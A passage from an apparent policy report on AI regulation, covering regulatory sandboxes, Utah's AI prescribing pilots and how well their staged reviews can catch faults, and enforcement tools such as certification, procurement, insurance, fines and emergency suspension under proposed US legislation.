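| EU AI Act sandboxes | Required by law; the 2026 amendments moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027 | Guidance, and no AI Act fines if it follows the agreed plan in good faith | Set in each plan |
| UK AI Growth Lab | The government proposed it in October 2025 | Temporary changes to specific rules | Not fixed in the proposal |
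| Utah | Running since 2024 | Waivers, capped penalties or time to fix violations | 12 months, with two extensions |
| Texas | In force since January 1, 2026 | Waivers of named state rules | 36 months, with extensions for good cause |
| SANDBOX Act | Senate bill, not passed | Waivers of federal regulations | Up to ten years in all |

The European version of the sandbox mostly clarifies rules. A company that builds a high-risk system can develop it with the regulator's advice and get a report that helps it prove compliance. But the company still has to meet the AI Act's requirements, and a sandbox can't permit a use that the Act bans. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its first round in 2025.

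The American and British designs go further because they can suspend rules. The UK government said it would not suspend some rules, including those on consumer protection, safety, workers' rights and intellectual property. Texas can't waive the prohibitions in its own AI law, such as the ban on systems meant to encourage self-harm. Regulators can waive only rules within their own authority, so Utah's agreements don't change federal law.

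Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes the act's waivers as temporary, lasting up to ten years. The White House science office would run the waiver program and could overrule an agency that refused a waiver. A company could build its whole business on a ten-year waiver, which would make the waived rule very hard to restore.

### Evidence from financial sandboxes

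Finance has the longest record with regulatory sandboxes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology firms in 2016, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 such programs in 57 countries. In the first two British rounds, 146 firms applied, the regulator accepted 50, and 41 tested a product.

Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020) that the British firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that had not entered. Their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%.

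Selection complicates this result because regulators pick promising firms. Suppose 100 firms apply, and half of them are strong. Strong firms raise money 60% of the time and weak firms 20%, whether or not they enter the sandbox. The regulator accepts 35 firms, 28 of them strong. About 52% of the accepted firms will raise money, compared with about 34% of the rejected ones, so the sandbox will look effective even though it had no effect on fundraising.

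Cornelli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing early entrants with firms that entered in later rounds, since the regulator had accepted both. They also matched entrants with similar firms that never entered. The results held in both comparisons. Still, a regulator admits firms that are ready to test, so early entrants may have been further along, and matching can't account for qualities that only the regulator saw.

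Even a perfect version of the study would tell us little about AI, because the amount investors put in doesn't measure whether customers were better off. Investors may also read admission as an official endorsement, which Utah tries to prevent by barring participants from advertising their agreements without permission. Health officials lack evidence about patients. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, sees proving that the tools work as the industry's biggest obstacle, ahead of policy.

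### The acne pilot and what its reviews can detect

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions in Utah. A patient scans their face with the company's app and enters a medical history. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The software must turn away or escalate minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

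Human review decreases in steps. For the first 100 patients, Utah requires two doctors to approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the software prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews the prescriptions weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The formula for clean test runs also gives the chance that a fault, if it strikes patients at random, appears at least once.

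| Patients checked | Fault affecting 1 patient in 100 | Fault affecting 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The two full-review stages will therefore almost certainly expose a common fault and will probably miss a rare one.

The figures hold only if reviewers recognize every fault they see. If each doctor notices 70% of faults, two doctors working independently will catch 91% in the first stage, and the single reviewer will catch 70% in the second. The chance of catching at least one fault by the 500th patient then falls to about 98% for the common fault and 31% for the rare one. Reviewers who see the software's answer first may also tend to accept it, so some should choose a treatment before seeing it.

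Faults take longer to find once reviewers check only a sample of prescriptions. With a 10% sample, an average of ten patients receive a faulty prescription for every one that a reviewer sees. At 2,000 patients a month and a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about five months for ten patients to receive one. For a 95% chance that reviewers have seen at least one faulty prescription, 29 patients would have to receive one. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients should catch a rash sooner, but not a problem that the patient can't feel or see.

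Faults that affect one group are easier to miss. Suppose the software misjudges one in ten patients with dark skin, who make up 3% of its users. The fault then affects 3 in 1,000 patients overall, so it has a 26% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 78% chance of appearing by the 500th. Even then, one or two errors could look like chance. A review of 50 patients from that group alone would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one error. The people running a pilot should therefore count patients by group before they reduce oversight.

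Before a pilot can leave the first stage, Utah also requires at least 95% agreement between the AI and doctors and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that require referring the patient to a human. If the state measured agreement over only 100 patients, a system that doctors disagree with in 8% of cases overall would still reach 95% about 18% of the time.

The rule on hard stops has a similar weakness. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, software that misses one in 20 still has a 60% chance of catching all ten, so the flaw could go unnoticed. Simulated patients can fill this gap cheaply. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. An outside evaluator could add several hundred cases involving pregnant or underage patients.

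### Renewing existing prescriptions

In Utah's better-known pilot, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system then checks a pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and sends anything complicated to a doctor. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

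The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three phases. Doctors review prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients after they do. Then doctors check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but the list gives no pass marks.

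Doctronic's supporting evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and doctors chose matching treatment plans 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and renewing a prescription is a different task from choosing urgent-care treatment.

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of live use. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. Either the first or the second physician accepted 97% of the recommendations. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

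Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72. Physicians questioned six or seven of those, and about two remained in doubt after a second review. The system held back the other 28, about nine of them unnecessarily.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. That second review could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has started an independent review. A fairer test would have two outside physicians judge the same random sample without seeing each other's answers.

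Agreement between the physicians and the AI also doesn't show what the AI failed to ask, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. That information might omit a worrying kidney test at another clinic. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. It weighed the benefits against ordinary practice, in which doctors often renew prescriptions with incomplete information too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed better record access among the improvements to the pilot.

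The original condition for leaving the first phase was also weak because 250 prescriptions across 190 drugs average only about 1.3 per drug. A drug that accounted for 1% of requests would have had an 8% chance of not appearing. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs before that group can advance, and it must also approve the move. Within a group, a fault affecting 1 prescription in 100 would have a 92% chance of appearing in the first phase. The state also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

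For a later psychiatric-renewal pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows four disagreements and then nine. These limits could be too strict or too loose, depending on what counts as a disagreement. According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with Doctronic's system as often as they agree with each other. If that rate is about 91%, even another doctor would fail a 98% test. A better standard would compare the AI's disagreement rate with the rate between doctors and set a separate, much stricter limit on errors that could injure someone.

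There is less evidence of benefit than of agreement. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had scheduled most benefit measurements for later phases. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. A trial that doesn't measure whether more patients take their medicine can show at most that the software does no harm.

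### Approving software changes in advance

Staged approval assumes that the system acting alone in the last stage is the one the doctors checked in the first, which may not be true. In its proposal, Doctronic promises continuous updates that feed clinical outcomes back into training. After the May results, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

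A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorize planned changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorizes the device and the plan together, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

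Suppose the FDA regulates the triage assistant that Cedar, the invented hospital group, buys. The vendor's plan could allow it to retrain the assistant every quarter and release only the versions that pass the test of 9,480 emergency cases described earlier. Each test needs fresh cases, so four updates a year would use almost 38,000.

This works best when the vendor can describe a change before making it. A vendor that builds on another company's general-purpose model may not know what the next version will do differently. The plan could then specify the test but not the change, and a regulator would have good reason to treat a new base model as a new product.

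Utah has to manage Doctronic's updates without the FDA. The agency said the program was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The state could write its own rules for updates into each agreement. For example, if the threshold for approving renewals were lowered, the affected drugs would go back to full review.

### When a regulator should wait or ban

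A live trial of a faulty system exposes real people to the fault. In Doctronic's second phase, 1,000 patients receive renewals before a doctor reviews them, so a fault affecting 1 in 1,000 patients would reach one on average. A wrong renewal of an acne cream might cause a rash, but Doctronic's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and wrongly renewing it could kill a patient with internal bleeding.

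Regulators should wait when the harm is irreversible and they can gather evidence without risking it. For example, a system can run in "shadow mode", in which it makes recommendations on real cases but nobody acts on them. Doctors decide as usual, and evaluators compare their decisions with the system's recommendations. This takes doctors no more time than Utah's first phase, and it can continue for thousands of cases. August AI, which joined the sandbox in October 2026, partly addresses the problem of risky drugs because its list of about 148 drugs starts with the safer ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

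No trial is large enough to detect a danger as rare as one user in ten million making a pathogen. The right evidence for such a danger comes from laboratory tests of whether the AI can help someone make a pathogen, done before outside users get access.

Whether the people affected by a trial have consented is a separate question. Nolla's patients chose the app and can ask for a human doctor at any time. But a person whose face appears on a police camera, or whose neighbor uses an AI system to fly a drone, hasn't agreed to take part. When companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, the EU's AI Act generally requires the informed consent of the people involved and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act exempts the police from getting consent where asking for it would defeat the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the person.

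A ban makes sense when better performance wouldn't resolve the objection. The AI Act, for example, prohibits most software that infers employees' emotions at work. Such software would be more intrusive if it were accurate, so a trial that proved its accuracy wouldn't justify allowing it.

The case against waiting is that the present system also harms patients. According to Doctronic's proposal, 24 of Utah's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who runs out of apixaban has a higher risk of stroke. A regulator should therefore compare the trial with the care that people would otherwise get. The case against waiting is strong for a prescription renewal in a county without doctors, but weak for people who can already reach their doctor by phone.

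### Are sandboxes deregulation?

Doctors have made this charge most forcefully in Utah. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on April 20 that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request may be a chance to notice a worsening illness, and that a system built to remove the visit could lose that chance.

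The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan. It also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

Critics can raise other concerns besides the missing consultation. The Associated Press reports that bills in several other states to license medical AI services draw on a template from the Cicero Institute, a nonprofit founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The waivers can also be broad. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Utah agreed not to enforce parts of its pharmacy and medical practice laws against Expect Fitness, which uses AI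 to draft pelvic-floor exercise plans. An exercise program has no obvious need for an exemption from pharmacy law. Companies also hope to expand. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the acne service might one day accept patients from age 13.

But Utah's program has also become stricter under criticism. The office now meets regularly with a working group from the medical board. Nolla met with the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions. The office has recruited outside evaluators and clarified who is liable when the AI makes a mistake, which Mello had found unclear in the Doctronic contract. The office will need the outside help, because it had about 40 proposals waiting when it briefed the board.

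The critics are right about any sandbox that suspends a rule without testing whether the rule is needed. This happens if nobody has written down which result would end the trial, if an agency that wants to keep the rule can be overruled, or if extensions can continue until customers depend on the product. The SANDBOX Act has the last two problems. Supporters are right when the rule blocks a product for reasons unrelated to the danger, users choose to take part and can easily leave, the harm is mild enough to repair, and the trial is large enough to find the faults that matter. Nolla's pilot meets most of these conditions, while Doctronic's renewals of blood thinners meet fewer.

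Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the office must make a new decision to allow anything beyond it. If the office published the independent review with that decision, and stated what result would have led it to say no, doctors and patients could judge whether the state was really running a test.

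## What follows when a standard is met or missed

Utah's pilots give companies legal relief for up to three years in return for supervision. Legislators can also offer a lasting reward to any company that meets a standard and penalize those that don't. Alder, the invented leading developer, might pay $5 million a year for a thorough audit. How seriously it takes the audit depends partly on what it would gain by passing or lose by failing.

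### Legal protection for certified companies

California's SB 813 originally offered developers legal protection for certified AI models. In the version Senator Jerry McNerney put forward in early 2025, state-approved private bodies would have certified the models. If a certified model later injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defense, which can defeat a lawsuit even if the victim proves their claims.

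Supporters expected developers to volunteer for inspection if passing made their legal risk predictable. Developers would have gained the most, along with certifiers, who would have had a valuable service to sell. Critics objected that victims would lose legal redress. For example, if a certified triage assistant ranked a heart attack as non-urgent after its vendor had ignored three hospitals' complaints about the same error, a complete liability shield would prevent the patient's family from recovering damages even if they proved all this.

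A complete shield also weakens the incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose the vendor has a 1% chance each year of owing $50 million in damages, an expected cost of $500,000. A safeguard that the standard doesn't require would cost $100,000 a year and halve the risk, saving the vendor an expected $250,000. The safeguard is worth buying without a shield, but a complete shield removes that saving because the vendor would owe no damages either way.

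The liability shield had been dropped by July 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the standards would be voluntary, and missing one wouldn't by itself make a company liable. Dropping the shield answers the objection about victims, but it also removes most of the reward for certification, since a certified company would get only a credential to show its customers.

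A legislature that wants to keep a liability shield could set up a fund to compensate victims. Since 1988, Americans injured by routine childhood vaccines have had to seek compensation first from a federal fund, financed by a small tax on each dose. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give immunity to independent verification organizations (IVOs), takes its definition of willful misconduct from a related law that protects makers of emergency drugs and vaccines. That law also created a compensation fund, but the bill would not. Victims could still sue the developer, because the immunity would cover only the verifier.

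Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbor for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practices. It is narrower than the one in the first version of SB 813, which would have protected the companies responsible for faults.

### Certification as evidence of due care

A weaker reward lets a company show its certificate in court as evidence that it was careful, while the victim can still argue that it wasn't. Most American courts already treat compliance with safety regulations this way in cases about defective products. A legislature can give the evidence more weight by creating a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the company took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise.

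Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained such a presumption for companies that followed its requirements and faced enforcement by the attorney general. The state replaced the Act in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast, so nobody learned whether the presumption worked. Ohio has gone further since 2018, letting a company defend itself against some data breach lawsuits by showing that its security program follows a recognized framework, such as NIST's. There is little evidence on whether this has reduced breaches.

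For the vendor in the example, the effect depends on how often the certificate lets it win cases it would otherwise lose. If the vendor wins half of those cases, the optional safeguard still saves $125,000 and is worth its cost. If it wins 70% of them, the safeguard saves only $75,000 and the vendor would do better not to buy it.

Companies could also game this version by presenting a certificate for an older release or a different function. The law should count a certificate only if it names the release and the use that caused the harm, and ignore it if the company hid a known fault. The certifier must also be independent. Illinois's rule for auditors is a starting point because it bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

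### Government purchasing

SOC 2 reports spread because large customers refused to buy without them, and governments can do the same with their own purchasing. Suppose public agencies account for 3% of Alder's revenue, or $600 million a year. Losing those sales would cost Alder 200 times the largest fine under any state frontier law. A purchasing rule would have no effect on Birch, the invented newcomer, if it has no government customers.

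The Pentagon's experience suggests that a contract clause isn't enough without outside checks. For years its contractors had to apply a list of NIST controls to protect sensitive information, but the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors weren't applying the controls consistently. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a program that requires many contractors to get outside certification.

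Brundage and colleagues want government contracts to require audits of frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defense. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint also includes a purchasing rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that this rule, like the blueprint's testing duties, depends on unfinished methods. A buyer can avoid much of this problem by starting with conditions it can already check, such as access controls, incident notices and the right to inspect logs.

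States could still use purchasing to enforce standards if Congress displaced their other rules on frontier AI. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets them regulate their own procurement of AI. California could therefore probably demand an audit as a condition of a contract, even if it could no longer require one by law.

A supplier can get around a purchasing rule by selling agencies a well-protected government edition and leaving its commercial service unchanged. Audits should therefore cover the company's practices as well as the government edition. An agency that badly wants the newest model may also waive the rule. Publishing each waiver, with a reason and an end date, would make routine waivers harder.

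### Insurance

An insurer can refuse to cover an AI company that has not been audited, or charge it more. Cyber insurance is a partial precedent. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. That gave companies a reason to install it, though it is hard to separate the insurers' influence from companies' own fear of ransomware.

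An insurance discount for certification may be too small to pay for the tests. Suppose that certification cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million claim against Dogwood, a fictional maker of scheduling software, from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected cost falls by $10,000 a year, so it can offer a discount of roughly that much at most. Quarterly attack tests with automated reruns would cost Dogwood $84,000 a year, so it would need another reason to buy them, such as a clinic that required them.

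Insurance gives companies even less incentive to prevent catastrophes because policies have limits. Suppose Alder has $500 million of coverage, and better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The expected loss to society would fall by $900 million a year, but the insurer's would fall by only $4.5 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, Alder's discount would be half a percent of the benefit to society.

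Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide these requests quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to the government to have explicit coverage for AI risks. Without that requirement, a developer could satisfy the buyer with a policy that excludes the most dangerous uses. The government's contract should list the harms the policy must cover and set a minimum amount of coverage. It should also require a policy under which the insurer must pay victims even if the developer lied on its application, but can then recover the money from the developer.

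### Fines compared with revenue

Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty in California at $1 million. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so an injured person can't sue under it.

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

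The table compares these maximums with the yearly revenue of Alder, which earns $20 billion, and of a developer that earns $1 billion. It assumes that violations with daily penalties last 30 days.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of $1 billion | Share of Alder's $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.3% | 0.015% |
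| FRONTIER Act (bill), ordinary duty | $30 million | 3% | 0.15% |
| EU, general-purpose model | 3% of turnover | 3% | 3% ($600 million) |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), defying an emergency order | $300 million | 30% | 1.5% |

Alder earns $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU's fixed amount matters more for a small company, since €15 million is roughly half of Birch's yearly revenue. These are maximums, and regulators usually impose less.

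Suppose Alder could release a model 30 days early by skipping the tests it had promised, and so earn an extra $10 million a day, or $300 million in total. A state fine of $3 million would take 1% of that gain, and the federal bill's $30 million fine would take 10%. The EU's $600 million fine would make skipping the tests unprofitable if Alder thought its chance of paying the full amount was more than 50%. Daily penalties work better when a company simply ignores a duty. Under the federal bill, a developer that refused for a year to publish a safety framework could owe $365 million.

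State fines may still influence a developer of Alder's size, because a public finding that it broke a safety law could drive customers away. But a state that wants the fine itself to deter large developers should tie it to revenue, as the EU does.

### Emergency suspension

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including its development and internal use. The Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The finding must be in writing and give the facts and main reasons.

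The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making that finding, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too close to wait. The schedule below shows the slowest path if the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
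| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the case |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the danger passes. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.

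Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The developer could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days but could overturn the order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. If the suspended model brought in about $27 million a day, half of Alder's revenue, Alder could lose $1.2 billion in the first 45 days.

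A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Alder could earn $27 million a day by continuing, so the criminal penalties matter more. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. A court could also order the company to stop. The order would cover fine-tuned copies of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so Alder couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model.

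The text also gives the Commerce Department an incentive not to publish relevant methods. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding only if the department has published such methods, so a department that published none could suspend a model with less evidence. Congress could fix this by requiring an assessment for every final order, with a statement of the assessment's limits if the methods are immature.

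No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would replace the unpublished criteria that officials used to block releases in 2026, at least when they cited catastrophic risk.

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would also require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill applies only to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced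 the bill.

### Corrective orders

Suppose Alder's IVO reports that a filter meant to block requests about pathogens fails once in every 50 attempts, and recommends a fix. Under the July text, Alder must tell the IVO how it will respond. The IVO then gives its opinion of that response, and Alder must send the opinion to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the report.

If Alder's answer is inadequate, the government has few options. Alder can face daily fines for failing to respond or misrepresenting what it did, but the verification section sets no fine for a weak fix. The attorney general can seek an injunction to enforce the bill's duties, but Alder would have met its duty by answering. If Alder had promised a better filter in its safety framework, officials could penalize it for breaking that promise. Otherwise they would have to wait until the danger was imminent enough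 to justify a suspension.

*Congress moves at tech pace* makes the same complaint about the July bill, that the government could see a great deal but act only on large events. Fathom, which supports the bill, asked for tools to make companies close gaps early.

Rep. Trahan's November 19 outline would fill this gap with corrective orders, which would let officials direct a developer to fix a specific weakness while its model stayed in use. The bill text had not been released by late November, so what officials would have to find before issuing an order, the deadlines and the right of appeal are still unsettled.

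Aviation regulators have long issued such orders. The Federal Aviation Administration issues hundreds of airworthiness directives a year, each requiring owners of an aircraft type or part to correct an unsafe condition, usually by a deadline. It rarely grounds an entire type, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can likewise ask a developer to reduce a serious risk before it restricts or recalls the model.

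An order on Alder's filter might allow 30 days for a repair and, until then, limit detailed biology answers to approved laboratories. Alder could choose how to repair the filter, and the IVO would then repeat the attack. If Alder missed the deadline, a daily fine of, say, 0.1% of its yearly revenue would come to $20 million, close to what a suspension would cost it.

### Objections from industry and safety groups

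Developers can fairly object that corrective orders would let officials design their products. An order that sets the required result and lets the developer choose the method would address much of that concern. The emergency power deserves more criticism because the same Secretary issues the order, appoints the hearing officer and makes the final decision, all before a judge can look at the evidence. A judge could instead hold a confidential hearing within a week and decide whether to pause the order. The order would stay in force until the judge ruled, so this change would reduce safety only slightly.

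Safety groups worry more that the government will act too late. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the July text lets developers decide for themselves, by weighing costs and benefits, whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block models that fail safety tests, so the industry isn't united against stronger government powers.

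Requiring government approval before every release would cause delays that a corrective order avoids. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, no order can recall the copies, so the case for approval before release is much stronger for open-weight models with dangerous abilities. For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, a corrective order could be enough if the developer keeps an older version ready for customers.

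Americans for Responsible Innovation also points out that the July text would override state laws immediately, while the verification market would take years to develop. The floor preemption in Trahan's outline would avoid most of this gap by leaving stronger state laws in force. A simpler alternative is to override each state duty only once its federal replacement is operating.

The July text has supporters too. Nat Purser of AVERI, an auditing research group, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases, but asked for further improvements. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

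### Keeping the rules current

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule. The June draft of the federal bill would have ended its preemption of state laws after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text has no expiry date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that it would permanently restrict states.

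But an expiry date can also end a useful rule that most legislators still support. Roll Call describes a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Its long-term renewal stalled partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to exemptions, such as preemption and safe harbors, than to protections. If Congress failed to renew a safe harbor, companies would face ordinary law again, but nobody would have to report incidents if the reporting rule lapsed.

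Technical details need to change more often than statutes, so legislators usually delegate them. SB 813 would have its commission publish standards and review them at least once a year. The California Chamber of Commerce objects that the bill doesn't say whether new standards must go through the state's normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review. The committee's analysis suggests requiring it. But full rulemaking for every new attack prompt would be too slow. The law could require public comment on pass marks and on which companies must comply, but let the agency replace test tasks immediately and publish a note explaining the change. An urgent change to a pass mark could take effect at once and lapse after 180 days unless the agency completed the normal process.

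A standard that refers to another document should name the edition it means. If a statute requires "the current NIST guidance", a future administration could weaken the legal duty by editing the guidance. If it names the 2026 edition, the duty could become obsolete. A sensible compromise is to name an edition and require the agency to accept or reject each new one within 90 days and give its reasons.

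Companies' own policies need review too. Latham & Watkins explain that Illinois will require large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and to publish and justify any material changes within 30 days. An auditor could compare the old and new versions to catch a developer that loosened a limit just before a model would have exceeded it.

Yearly reviews can still miss a sudden change, so some events should trigger one early. These include a serious incident and the appearance of a model below the compute threshold that matches the best covered model on dangerous tasks, as Birch's does. The agency should then have to decide within a fixed period whether to extend the rules to such models, and publish its reasons if it declines. The FRONTIER Act would therefore have to let the Under Secretary lower its thresholds as well as raise them.
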